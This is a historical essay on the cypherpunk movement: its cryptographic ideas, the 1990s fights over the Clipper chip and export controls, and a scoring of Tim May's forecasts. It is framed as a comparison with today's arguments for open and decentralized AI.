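# What the Cypherpunks' Forecasts Say About Decentralized AI

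## Who were the cypherpunks, and what were they trying to build?

The cypherpunks were programmers, engineers and activists who gathered around a mailing list in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992. They wanted to protect privacy and liberty by writing and spreading cryptographic software. Their main founders were Tim May, a physicist who had retired young from Intel; Eric Hughes, a software engineer; and John Gilmore, an early Sun Microsystems employee who had left with a fortune. They put their hopes in strong cryptography, meaning encryption that no known attacker, including governments, can break by computation if the key stays secret. Some advocates of open and decentralized artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar argument about AI.

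### The cryptography they started from

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed the same key, because the key that scrambled a message also unscrambled it. One person had to get the key to the other, and anyone who intercepted it could read every message that followed. A central registry of keys would have solved the delivery problem, but everyone would have had to trust the registry. In *Crypto Rebels*, a report for *Wired*, Levy (1993) traces Whitfield Diffie's dislike of that kind of arrangement to the 1960s, when he was helping to look after a shared computer at MIT. Passwords protected the users' files, but Diffie saw that a manager served with a subpoena would hand over the files rather than go to jail. In 1975, working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, he found a way for each person to hold their own key, now called public-key cryptography.

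Chaum's *Security Without Identification* (1985) explains public-key cryptography with a non-mathematical analogy. A codebook has two halves, like a French–English and English–French dictionary, except that both sides are in English and the words are paired at random. If the front half turns "pages" into "cat", the back half turns "cat" into "pages". You keep the front half (your private key) and give copies of the back half (your public key) to anyone who wants one. A friend can write to you in secret by translating a letter with the public half, because only your private half can translate it back. You can also translate a message with your private half. Anyone with the public half can then recover the message and know that it came from you, so the translation serves as a digital signature.

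A patient snoop could reverse a paper codebook by searching through it, but real systems use numbers so large that the search is hopeless. The best known is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. May (1994) reprinted a small example of RSA in *The Cyphernomicon*, his long list of questions and answers for the group, but it contains an arithmetic error that he left for readers to find. Here is an example that works. You multiply two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. You then subtract one from each prime and multiply the results, 2 × 10, to get 20. Next, you pick two numbers whose product is one more than 20, such as 3 and 7. You publish 33 and 3, and keep 7 secret. To send you the number 4, a friend computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. You compute 31⁷ and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3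 and 11 can work out your 7. Factoring 33 is easy, but no known method can do the same on existing computers when the numbers are many hundreds of digits long.

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it cannot. Metadata is data about a communication other than its content (who, when, where, how much). An anonymous remailer is a server that removes the sender's name from an email before forwarding it. Digital cash is electronic money designed to be as untraceable as banknotes.

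### Chaum's warning

Encryption hides what people say. Chaum, a cryptographer then working in Amsterdam, thought this part of the problem was already under control and worried more about metadata, which he called "tracing information". Phone companies were starting to keep computerized records of who called whom and when. Shops, banks and public agencies also kept records, filed under the same few identifiers, such as a name and date of birth or a national number, so anyone who obtained several sets could link them. A computer could infer a person's habits, whereabouts and associates from ordinary purchases. Chaum thought this was leading to a "dossier society", and he expected people to behave differently once they suspected that someone was watching. He made the same case to a wider public in *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, a Scientific American article that describes a single dossier on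 a person's life, including phone calls, magazine subscriptions and taxes.

He proposed breaking the links between the records. Each person would carry a "card computer" about the size of a pocket calculator. They could buy it wherever they liked, and it would contain nothing hidden from its owner. The card would use a different pseudonym with every organization. It could also carry a credential from one organization to another, changing the pseudonym on the way, so that the second organization would learn only that its customer was creditworthy.

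Chaum used a story about a dinner to explain how a message could be impossible to trace. Two friends take you to a restaurant, and the waiter says that one of the three of you has already paid. Your friends toss a coin behind a menu, where you can't see it. Each calls out how it landed, except that a friend who paid calls the opposite. If the two calls agree, neither friend paid, so you did. If they differ, one of them paid, but you can't tell which because you never saw the coin. A faster computer wouldn't help, because what you heard doesn't contain the answer. Chaum stressed that his protection against linking individuals' pseudonyms came with a proof, whereas the codes that protected organizations from cheats relied on the unproven belief that certain calculations were too hard.

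Organizations would hold signed evidence against people who broke agreements, and clearinghouses could cut off persistent defaulters, so the system was not a plan for escaping the law. Chaum thought businesses would gain from it too. On the article's last page he turned to politics, writing that large automated transaction systems were coming regardless and that their design might affect the centralization of the economy, basic liberties and even democracy. He expected whichever design came first to gain momentum and become hard to reverse. Organizations that could see everything would keep growing, he argued, but separate, unlinkable relationships might turn that trend around.

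The cypherpunks adopted almost all of this diagnosis. May told newcomers to read the article, along with *1984* and *Atlas Shrugged*. But he drew his own political conclusions from the article. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, he credited Chaum with the key concepts, though he did not claim that Chaum shared those conclusions.

### From a living room to a mailing list

May had been circulating a "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" since 1988. In 1991 Gilmore told a conference on computers and freedom that he wanted to guarantee private communication "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) treats that line as an early statement of the whole program. That June the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which put public-key encryption on personal computers. He gave it away because he feared the government would outlaw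 cryptography, and he wanted copies everywhere before it did.

Anderson writes in *Cypherpunk Ethics* that about twenty activists met in a living room in the Berkeley area in September 1992. At one of the first meetings, Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine *Mondo 2000*, told them they were "just a bunch of cypherpunks", a pun on "cipher" and on cyberpunk, the science fiction genre about hackers and oppressive corporations. The group kept the name. Later meetings took place at Gilmore's company, Cygnus Support, and the mailing list ran on a computer he owned. Hughes administered the list. The group had no leader or budget and took no votes.

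The slogan "Cypherpunks write code" came from Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993. Hughes argued that somebody has to write the software that defends privacy, that nobody can destroy it once it is free and widely copied, and that laws against it apply only within a nation's borders. So the group would build and publish its tools without waiting for anyone's approval.

May guessed that under 10% of the subscribers wrote serious code and under 5% wrote security software. He called the slogan "Cypherpunks write code" "a clarifying statement, not an imperative". It expressed a preference for working tools over argument, and the group's best example was its remailers. Hughes wrote the first one in a weekend, spending the first day learning the programming language. A user could send a message through several remailers by putting it in nested encrypted envelopes, one for each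 stop. Each remailer opened its own envelope, found the next address and sent the rest along. With a long enough chain, no single remailer had both the sender's address and the final destination. About twenty were running when May described them, and he saw no reason why there should not be hundreds within a few years.

Gilmore preferred to work through the courts. According to Levy, Gilmore sued for the release of 30-year-old government manuals on codebreaking, and a friend then found two of them on library shelves. The Justice Department warned Gilmore that distributing them could violate the Espionage Act, which carried a sentence of up to ten years in prison. He alerted the press, and two days after a newspaper ran the story, the government declassified the texts.

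### Three different hopes

Everyone on the list wanted encryption free of government control. They disagreed about what it was for.

Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He gave the example of buying a magazine with cash, where the clerk doesn't need to know who you are. An email provider needs to know where to deliver a message and what to charge for it, but not what the message contains. Hughes did not expect the state to disappear, and he wrote little about government in the manifesto beyond its attempts to regulate cryptography. He also wrote that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate in it, and that it has to be part of a social contract to become widespread.

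May wanted much more. He used the term "crypto anarchy" for a society in which encrypted, anonymous dealings escape government control, and defined it as anarcho-capitalism in cyberspace, with markets that no state could tax or regulate. He wrote that tax avoidance would be "a major attraction for many" and noted that some of the group liked the trouble this would cause for law enforcement. He thought the cyberpunk novelists were wrong to imagine a future under giant corporations. He saw corporations as one kind of community among many, and as useful allies, since any ban on encryption would hurt business immediately.

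Others on the list did fear corporations. Hughes named them alongside governments as large, faceless organizations that would never grant privacy out of kindness. One company, RSA Data Security, held the American rights to public-key cryptography, and Levy found activists who disliked one firm controlling so broad an idea. Some of them doubted that a respectable business would refuse if the government pressed it to sell weaker products.

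Scholars disagree about how much this third group shaped the movement. In *Against technocratic authoritarianism*, Beltramini (2020) argues that historians have relied too heavily on the libertarian label. He places the cypherpunks in a Bay Area tradition of resistance to both state and corporate control that goes back through punk to the Berkeley student protests of 1964. The link is real, since some cypherpunks had been at those protests, but much of the argument rests on resemblance, and it is less convincing about May. Beltramini reads May's hope of undermining "so-called democratic governments" as a complaint about a democracy that had stopped working. Given what May wrote about taxes, it seems simpler to take him at his word. Beltramini is surely right that May wrote most of the group's literature, so the written record overstates how widely the members shared his views. Ramiro and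 de Queiroz describe a mailing list whose members ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists.

These differences affect what would count as success. If people could chat and shop without leaving a trail, and still paid their taxes, Hughes would have most of what he asked for, but May would be badly disappointed.

### A very small group

Beltramini puts the mailing list at about 100 members in November 1992. *MEETING SUMMARY* (1993), a note to the list, reports more than 400 members by April 1993 and 40 people at the latest meeting, including those who joined by audio link from Boston and Washington. Tim May put the membership at 500 to 700 in 1994, with many students, programmers and libertarians among them.

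The cypherpunks were a narrow group. The media scholar Finn Brunton, in an interview in DW's *Real Sci-Fi* (2019), describes the pioneers of digital cash, a circle that overlapped with the cypherpunks, as almost all white men in early middle age who worked in computing and lived in the same four or five postal codes. The mailing list reached further, since anyone with an email address could join, and May described its members as scattered around the world. But it drew on people who already had internet access and strong feelings about cryptography, and few people had both in 1993. May admitted to Levy that his side would lose if Americans voted on the issue, but he did not think this mattered, because he believed the change would come through technology and was already under way.

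### The AI terms, and why people compare the two movements

Today's AI models are essentially very long lists of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and anyone with the finished list and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and customers send requests to the developer's servers or a partner's. Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run AI models. Decentralized training means training one model over the internet on computers in many places, often with different owners. Developers of the largest models have usually kept their training machines close together, in one or a few data centers.

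*Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public* (Myers West, 2018) describes the cypherpunks as imagining that individuals would gain agency through anonymity, and as using encryption to resist institutional power. Advocates of open and decentralized AI now make a similar argument about downloadable models: if people have a tool of their own, which spreads by copying and which nobody can recall, they will depend less on a few large institutions. The worry that the first few companies to build powerful AI will set the terms on which everyone else uses it also resembles Chaum's point about momentum. Skeptics answer that any home computer can run a cipher, while training a leading model takes an amount of compute that few organizations can afford. Both sides are arguing about a future that has barely begun, but the cypherpunks made their forecasts more than thirty years ago, long enough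 to compare them with what happened.

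## What did they predict, and how can the predictions be scored?

Most of the forecasts on record are Tim May's, because he wrote more than anyone else in the group. The earliest are in his *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, a one-page pastiche of the *Communist Manifesto* from the summer of 1988. He added dozens more in the *Cyphernomicon* in 1994, mainly in chapters 2, 16 and 17. He discussed some of the same subjects more cautiously in *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (1997), written for a conference panel on digital money. Researchers at Elon University have compiled a database of early-1990s predictions about the internet. It includes May's remarks to Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, for Kelly's 1994 book *Out of Control*, and a 1995 talk by Jon Matonis, who ran a research organization for private currencies.

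### Four claims in one forecast

Most of these forecasts combine four claims, and each can turn out right or wrong on its own. The tool claim is that the technology will exist and work. The survival claim is that governments will be unable to suppress it. The use claim is that enough people will use it for it to matter. The power claim is that power will move from large institutions to individuals as a result. A shift in power supports this last claim only if the technology's use caused it, because a government can lose revenue or authority for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

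Together, these four claims sound more likely than they are because people tend to hear them as a single prediction. If each claim has an 80% chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones have, the chance that all four come true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A forecaster can also be right about the tool, its survival and its use but wrong about power, which is the part most people cared about.

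Here are twelve of the predictions, with the claim or claims that each mainly makes:

| Subject | Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous networks | May, 1988 | Faster computers will make the ideas "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable" | "The next ten years", so 1998 | Tool, survival |
| Intellectual property | May, 1988 | Cryptography will "dismantle the barbed wire around intellectual property" | None | Power |
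| Black markets | May, 1988 | Crypto anarchy "will allow illicit and stolen materials to be traded" | None | Use (a harm) |
| Encryption | May to Kelly, published 1994, in the Elon University database | "Encryption always wins" | None | Survival |
| Remailers | May, 1994 | "hundreds of remailers, in many countries" | None | Tool, use |
| Spread of encryption | May, 1994 | Use will grow, "at first by people with something to hide, and then by others" | None | Use |
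| Digital cash | May, 1994 | Cash that is "untraceable and anonymous" is "also coming" | None | Tool |
| Data havens | May, 1994 | People will use them "to bypass local restrictive laws" | None | Survival, use |
| Tax | May, 1994 | "Starvation of government tax revenues" | None in 1994; "decades" in 1997 | Power |
| The state | *Cyphernomicon*, 1994 | State power will decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly" | None, but "coming, and fast" | Power |
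| Government money | Matonis, 1995, in the Elon University database | Digital cash has "vast implications" for "a government's money monopoly and taxing authority" | None | Power |
| Extortion | May, 1997 | With digital cash, collecting a payoff becomes "almost unstoppable" | None | Use (a harm) |

A data haven is a store of records in a place where an unwelcome law doesn't apply. May's example was a computer in Belize holding old bankruptcies and bad debts. A lender could consult it even though American law, as he described it, put such records off limits after seven years.

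May set only one firm deadline. In the manifesto he expected computers to become fast enough within ten years to make the ideas practical and unstoppable, which covers the tool and survival claims. He gave no date there for the changes to taxation, corporations or property. In 1997 he guessed that the tax effects would take "decades" to be felt in a major way. Taken literally, that means at least two decades, or 2017 at the earliest, so 2005 was too early to declare the forecast wrong.

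Eleven of the twelve predictions are May's. He warned readers not to mistake his chapter on crypto anarchy for the beliefs of all or even most cypherpunks, and wrote that several members who had thought the subject through found the conclusions disturbing. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist outside the group, made opposing forecasts.

### The harms they expected

May wrote in the manifesto that many of the state's worries "will be valid", and he listed drug dealers, tax evaders, foreign agents, traders in national secrets, and markets for assassination and extortion. He thought none of this would stop the technology from spreading. When Kelly told him that anonymity seemed ideal for ransom notes, blackmail and insider trading, May answered with other uses, such as whistleblowing, confessions, dating advertisements and medical information that the authorities didn't want people to have.

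His 1997 paper explains the extortion forecast. The police usually catch an extortionist when he collects the money or spends it. If he sends his threat through a chain of remailers and demands untraceable digital cash, he never has to appear in person. A domestic ban on digital cash would not help the victim much, because a single bank issuing it anywhere in the world would be enough, and the victim would have a strong reason to use that bank.

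May made a similar argument about spying, and he supported it by building BlackNet, a working market for secrets, as a demonstration. It used PGP, remailers and a public message board to let a buyer and seller find each other and correspond without either learning who the other was. It lacked only an untraceable way to pay. May wrote that nobody used it for espionage, although he received a few strange offers, and Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, told its staff to report any contact with it. This is decent evidence that the messaging part worked in the 1990s, but we can learn little from it about how many people would want such a market.

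These forecasts of harm need scoring along with the hopeful ones. If extortion through untraceable payments became common, that would count in favor of May's foresight. The harms also complicate the claim about power. In 1994 May listed a widening gap between rich and poor, or between people who could use the new tools and people who couldn't, as a drawback of crypto anarchy. If he was right, power might leave governments but reach only a small, capable minority.

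May did not entirely regret the drawbacks he listed. He wrote that assassination markets would have "some good aspects", because politicians would be among the intended victims. The technology writer Eric Drexler was aghast when he heard about these ideas in 1988 and, by May's account, told him it was immoral even to keep working out the implications.

### Scoring the tax forecast

May told Kelly that, in the long term, "this stuff nukes tax collection". This forecast is useful to analyze because it depends on all four claims and May later explained much of his reasoning.

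The tool has to be digital cash that hides both the payer and the recipient. Cash that hides only the payer is useful to shoppers, but it doesn't help anyone evade income tax, which the recipient owes. May knew this, and by 1997 he considered the tool claim nearly settled. Banks working with Chaum's company, DigiCash, already offered an early version. It did not necessarily hide both parties, but May thought a few simple steps would fix that.

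Survival is a fairly easy test for digital cash to pass. May's argument about extortion implies that governments would have to close every issuer in every country, because a single remaining one would keep the system going. He expected governments to try regulation but doubted that they could enforce it. He conceded that random inspection of internet traffic, together with very harsh penalties, might push digital cash "out of the mainstream for the foreseeable future", though he called that a police state and not a compromise. In that case, digital cash would pass the test even though hardly anyone used it.

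The use claim is much harder to satisfy. If one taxpayer in a hundred, each with an average tax bill, stopped paying, the government would lose 1% of its revenue from that tax. Starving it would require either a large share of the population or a small group with a great deal of money. May was surprisingly cautious about this in 1997. He called it "far-fetched" that large numbers of people would receive untraceable salaries within the next decade or two, and noted that many businesses want to make payments openly so that they can claim deductions. He expected more from consultants, art dealers and frequent travelers, who could keep money offshore and spend it abroad.

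The power claim would be confirmed only if tax revenue ended up lower than it would have been without the technology, and if individuals were the ones who gained. A multinational company hiding its profits wouldn't count. Kelly predicted instead that for every new way of disguising a transaction, a "digital IRS" would find a new way of watching. May dismissed this by saying that encryption always wins, but Kelly's tax collector might never need to break any encryption. He could look at the house, the employer or the bank account on the other side of the exchange. May also answered that people can launder digital money or leave it abroad, but this depends on their behavior and on banks' willingness to help, so it can't be as certain as mathematics.

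### How many users are enough?

A low number of users alone does not refute May. He described crypto anarchy as "a movement of individual opting out", not of mass change, and thought there was little chance of educating the public. In 1994 he said his goal was to release strong cryptography in a form that nobody could take back. He wrote that this did not require wide use, although wide use was "generally a good idea". He thought it might be enough to place the tools and some remailers at key sites outside the United States.

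May repeated the point two years later in *The Road to Crypto Anarchy* (1996). In reply to people who said that nobody can live in cyberspace, he agreed that many would never enter it. If enough of his own kind were there and secure, he wrote, "I'll settle for that." The 1997 paper focuses on "the margins", meaning people with a strong motive to take legal risks, and he doubted that "Joe Sixpack" would join them soon.

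How many users are enough therefore depends on the power claim. A market for military secrets needs a handful of sellers, Hughes's kind of privacy needs the cooperation of ordinary people, and the tax forecast needs a large share of national income. May sometimes wrote as though the small numbers that were enough for secrets would also be enough for taxes, and his hedge doesn't defend that claim. He also forecast a "snowballing effect", in which news of surveillance would lead more and more people to encrypt, and low use would count against that forecast.

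### Why fair scoring is difficult

Some of the wording is too loose to test. Matonis's "vast implications" would fit almost any outcome. May's forecast about the state is more specific, but it can mean at least two things. In January 1996 an anonymous subscriber proposed "weak cryptoanarchy", in which people form online communities that nobody can break up by force and existing governments carry on. May (1996) replied in *Re: weak cryptoanarchy* that his own paper seemed to have anticipated the point. In November 1997 he went further in *Re: Freemen and Serfs* (May 1997), denying that he had ever predicted overall anarchy. He said he had predicted only that "certain people, certain organizations" would use untraceable communication to get around laws and dominant institutions.

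Stated that way, the forecast could hardly fail, because somebody will use almost any tool to get around some law. He had made a stronger claim in 1994, when he wrote that he had realized years earlier that these technologies "meant the end of governments as we know them". Both of the later messages carried his usual signature, which ended its list of the elements of crypto anarchy with "collapse of governments". But he had also qualified his claims, writing in the *Cyphernomicon* that he had "never claimed the tax system will collapse totally, or overnight". It is fairest to score the strong and weak versions separately, so that success with one does not offset failure with the other.

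It is just as hard to tell whether he thought a middle course was possible. In the "No Middle Ground" section of the 1997 conference paper, he argued that the real choice was between a total state and crypto anarchy. Later that year, when an anonymous writer doubted that it was all or nothing, May called the all-or-nothing reading a common misunderstanding of his views and agreed that the two could exist side by side.

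Missing dates cause a different problem. May compared the change he expected to the fall of the Berlin Wall, which had seemed permanent until it came down. No one can show that a forecast of sudden change is wrong if it gives no date, because the change may always come next year. The date of the prediction itself can also be uncertain. The Elon database contains what look like placeholder dates: it lists May's remarks to Kelly under 1 January 1992, although the book came out in 1994, and Matonis's June 1995 talk under 1 January 1995.

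May once put numbers on his forecast. In September 1996 he gave his side about an 80% chance of winning and perhaps a 30% chance of having already won. A standard way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. But May used "win" in two senses. One was passing a point of no return, after which there would be too many encrypted channels to shut down, which is a survival claim. The other was arriving at a libertarian or anarcho-capitalist society, which is a power claim. He thought the first would pull the world toward the second. If only the survival claim came true, his 80% would score 0.04 as a forecast of survival and 0.64 as a forecast of power.

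Scorers can also easily choose quotations in hindsight. People remember "Encryption always wins" because it is short and confident. In the same year that Kelly's book appeared, the *Cyphernomicon* included May's warning that purists avoid words like "unbreakable", because "all crypto is economics" and an opponent can always bribe someone for the key or break in and steal it. A writer who quotes only the slogan or only the warning can make May look foolish or wiser than he was. May also graded himself selectively. He was proud in 1994 that so much of the manifesto remained accurate, but the successes he named (remailers, anonymous communication and systems based on reputation) belong mainly to the tool claim. In another chapter he listed reasons why most of the group's ideas had not yet happened.

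May's best defense is that he was not really predicting. He described his work as "examination of trends and the implications of certain things", and compared unbreakable cryptography to steel girders, which change what an architect can build without determining what anyone will build. He answered "We don't know" to the question of how anyone could know that the right institutions would emerge. This defense deserves some weight, because a claim about what a technology would lead to remains untested if nobody builds the technology. If untraceable digital cash never comes into general use, for instance, his reasoning about its effect on taxes might still be sound.

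The defense doesn't cover all of May's claims, because he also predicted that the "if" would come true. He wrote that digital cash was coming and that crypto anarchy was coming fast, and both predictions can be judged right or wrong.

### Victory in 2001, defeat in 2005

In January 2001 Steven Levy published *Crypto: How the Code Rebels Beat the Government—Saving Privacy in the Digital Age*, a history of the movement. Salon (2001) quoted him on the mood the year before, when people expected cryptography to protect music, medical records and company meetings, and to be "our privacy safety net".

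Levy's view was more guarded than his subtitle. In *Steven Levy*, a discussion that Castellani (2001) opened on the WELL, an early online community, Levy said he had written the last chapter to show that cryptography was no panacea and that crypto anarchy "ain't around the corner". He also thought the government had known it could not wipe out strong cryptography and had been fighting to keep it from becoming a standard part of everyone's software. So he was declaring victory on the survival of strong cryptography, with some hope about its use, but he did not accept May's version of the power claim.

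The subtitle soon seemed outdated. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance. A reviewer for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) then found the subtitle's words about saving privacy ironic and complained that Levy had treated the wins of the 1990s as final.

In December 2005, the German hacker Frank Rieger and the Dutch hacker Rop Gonggrijp gave a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker meeting. "We lost the war for privacy," Rieger said in *We Lost The War*, adding "at least for now". He granted that their side had won a few battles, including the one against the Clipper chip, an American plan for encryption hardware whose keys the government could obtain. But he described a future of data mining and permanent emergency, in which the state could know enough about everyone to prosecute anyone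 it disliked.

Levy and Rieger contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Rieger was judging who had the power to watch whom, and he did not say that governments had managed to ban encryption. A tool can survive while the people it was meant to protect lose power. The nearly five years between the two verdicts also mattered. Levy finished his book before the attacks, and Rieger spoke after Europe had decided to require the storage of communications data.

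Five years later, in *My keynote at 27C3*, Gonggrijp (2010) partly withdrew this verdict: "we did not lose the war, at least not completely and not everywhere." Germany's Constitutional Court had stopped the police from scanning license plates at random, set strict limits on spying on people's computers and thrown out the country's data retention law. He thought the Netherlands, which has no such court, was still getting worse. The improvement he described came from judges rather than software, and whether the war was lost now depended on the country as well as the year.

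In 2015, Rieger and Gonggrijp graded their own predictions as "mostly right" in *Ten years after We Lost The War*, with the price of oil as the exception. Rieger now said that the war they had lost was for a direct route to a positive utopia, a much broader goal than privacy. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, have since given their own verdicts on what encryption achieved.

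Critics had told Rieger and Gonggrijp that it made no sense to talk of winning and losing, because defending civil liberties is a struggle that never ends. Gonggrijp agreed that the struggle never ends, but replied that some changes are much easier to prevent than to undo. Once a state records everything, he said, the institutions that grow up around the recordings are very hard to remove.

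## Did governments fail to stop strong cryptography?

The American government never banned strong cryptography at home, but it used export law and its own purchasing power to try to keep it out of the products most people buy. The government could not get rid of the technology, but it did delay its inclusion in ordinary software. Whether it failed therefore depends partly on whether it was trying to eliminate strong cryptography or to delay its spread.

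### PGP and the 40-bit limit

Until 1996 American law treated encryption products as munitions. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favors strong encryption, explains that the State Department refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient about software for banks. Companies such as Microsoft and Lotus made a weaker edition for foreign customers. Many smaller firms could not afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to Americans too, so the export rule also weakened encryption in the United States.

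A 40-bit key is a string of forty 0s and 1s, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles that number. In July 1998 John Gilmore and the cryptographer Paul Kocher won a prize with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and tested almost 100 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and at that speed it could try every 40-bit key in about 11 seconds. Dorothy Denning and William Baugh describe the machine in a chapter of Ludlow's collection *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*. They calculated that no number of existing computers could find a 128-bit key, the length that PGP used, in the same way.

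Phil Zimmermann had released PGP only on American sites, but copies soon reached other countries. The Justice Department spent three years investigating whether he had broken the export rules, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The rules were hard to apply to something so easy to copy. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a textbook that included encryption code, along with a disk holding the same text. Officials said he could export the book but not the disk. PGP's supporters later used this distinction between print and disk. Denning and Baugh's *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997) reported that dozens of volunteers had scanned the code of PGP 5.0 from a printed copy and put the program on a server in Norway.

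So the claim about tools came true well before the 1998 deadline May had set, at least for encryption. By then, no single government could stop PGP, but American companies still needed a license to export most products with keys longer than 56 bits.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed giving the public strong encryption while keeping the government's ability to wiretap. The plan was a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of users' keys so that authorities can decrypt with legal permission. Telephone makers would install a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury so that neither could decrypt a call alone.

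The chip encrypted each call with Skipjack, a secret cipher from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It also transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police with a wiretap order could use that block to identify the chip, collect both halves of its key and decrypt the call. The receiving chip checked the block and would not decrypt the call if the check failed.

In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to get around this. The check was only 16 bits long, so about one random fake in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a computer try fakes until one worked, then use the government's cipher to make a call that the other chip accepted and the police could not decrypt.

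The plan was already unpopular. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received on it were positive, and 80% of Americans opposed it in a CNN/Time poll in March 1994. The cypherpunks planned boycotts of AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in a phone. Whitfield Diffie objected that escrow brought back the trusted third party that public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Buyers also had reason to refuse the chips, which were expensive and made by only one supplier.

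Clipper was voluntary, and the government had hoped to create a market for it by buying large numbers. When that failed, the Clinton administration tried software versions in which licensed private companies would hold the keys, and offered easier exports to firms that took part. Two setbacks in 1997 badly damaged that plan too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to recommend key escrow. Almost a dozen experts, including Diffie, Blaze, Ron Rivest and Gilmore, concluded that such systems would cost more and be less secure for all users.

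### The export rules give way

The government relaxed its export limits in four steps, according to Kehl and colleagues:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | Commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, as part of a push for key escrow |
| September 1998 | Companies could export 56-bit products without a license or an escrow plan, and banking and health products got further concessions |
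| September 1999 | The White House announced an end to almost all limits on retail products, whatever their key length |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department issued the new rules, which also freed publicly available source code |

Restrictions remained on sales to sanctioned countries and some foreign government users.

Daniel Bernstein was suing the government throughout this period. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it on paper and online. He argued that code is speech and that requiring a license to publish it violates the First Amendment. A judge had dismissed a similar claim from Karn in 1996, but Bernstein won in a district court and again before an appeals panel in May 1999. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the new rules came out first, so the case never produced a final ruling on whether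 the old ones were constitutional.

### What decided it?

Kehl and colleagues give much of the credit to a coalition of activists, experts and companies, but they were writing to persuade Washington not to restart the conflict, so they had some reason to emphasize organizing. The order of the concessions suggests that money mattered more. Banks got relief early, and in August 1999 an official panel recommended allowing exports of 128-bit encryption, which was already standard in online commerce. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range is too wide to trust much, but members of Congress were listening to such arguments. A bill to lift the controls eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives.

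Foreign competition made the controls hard to defend even on security grounds. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 companies in nearly 70 foreign countries that made or sold encryption products. On average, these products were about as good as American ones, so a foreign government or drug cartel could buy strong encryption outside the United States.

The courts probably mattered less to the overall decision. The appeals panel's ruling for Bernstein, only four months before the White House announcement, may have added pressure, but the government could still have won the rehearing. The exemption for public source code is the part that looks most like a response to his case.

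Commerce may explain why the export limits ended when they did, but business interests alone might not have prevented a backdoor. Companies wanted to sell abroad, and one way to get permission was to accept key escrow. Several were already designing escrow systems. In August 1997 Bill Stewart, a subscriber to the cypherpunks' list, observed in *Dorothy Denning changes Escrow position* that industry's support for escrow came mainly from firms that got to export in return. Activists and cryptographers made that bargain much less attractive by discrediting escrow, which helps explain why the limits ended without a backdoor.

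May had expected business to be an ally, and the claim that the technology would survive held up for encryption. But the export limits were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s because their software still contained the old code. By then those keys took only hours to break.

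### How did the other side's forecasts do?

Denning, who taught at Georgetown University, led the outside panel that reviewed Skipjack and became one of Clipper's main public defenders. In *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway*, from December 1994, she made two tentative forecasts. The first, preserved in Elon University's database, was that market forces could come to favor key escrow. Companies would want spare keys in case they lost their own, sellers would want easier exports, the government would buy escrowed products, and others would then need compatible ones. The second was that, without escrow, court-ordered wiretaps and seizures of records could become "tools of the past".

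She expanded on the market argument in *The future of cryptography* (1996), where she rejected May's view that crypto anarchy was inevitable. She wrote that voluntary escrow might fail because products without it would be cheaper and PGP was spreading quickly. If encryption began to cripple policing, she suggested, governments could license encryption products and ban the sale of those that gave the police no access. She conceded that this would have worked better several years earlier, before PGP was on the internet, which is close to May's own argument for releasing the software early.

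Denning's market forecast was half right. In a 2001 afterword for Ludlow's book, she reported a large market for recovering stored data, because companies wanted protection against losing it. There was practically no market for escrow of communications, which the police wanted. Her forecast had also relied on the export advantage, which the government removed when it let everyone export.

Her study with Baugh, who worked for the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, tested part of the second forecast. In early 1997 they emailed a questionnaire to specialist lists of investigators, asked the FBI for figures and talked to people they knew in law enforcement. They heard of a few investigations that encryption had derailed, including two thefts of intellectual property and one case of counterfeiting. In most cases the police had got past the encryption because suspects handed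 over their keys or left them on a disk, or because investigators guessed the password. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, had used his Russian code name as his password. A firm that recovered locked data told them that 90% of the systems it broke had failed outside the encryption itself. These findings fit May's remark that "all crypto is economics" better than his slogan that encryption always wins.

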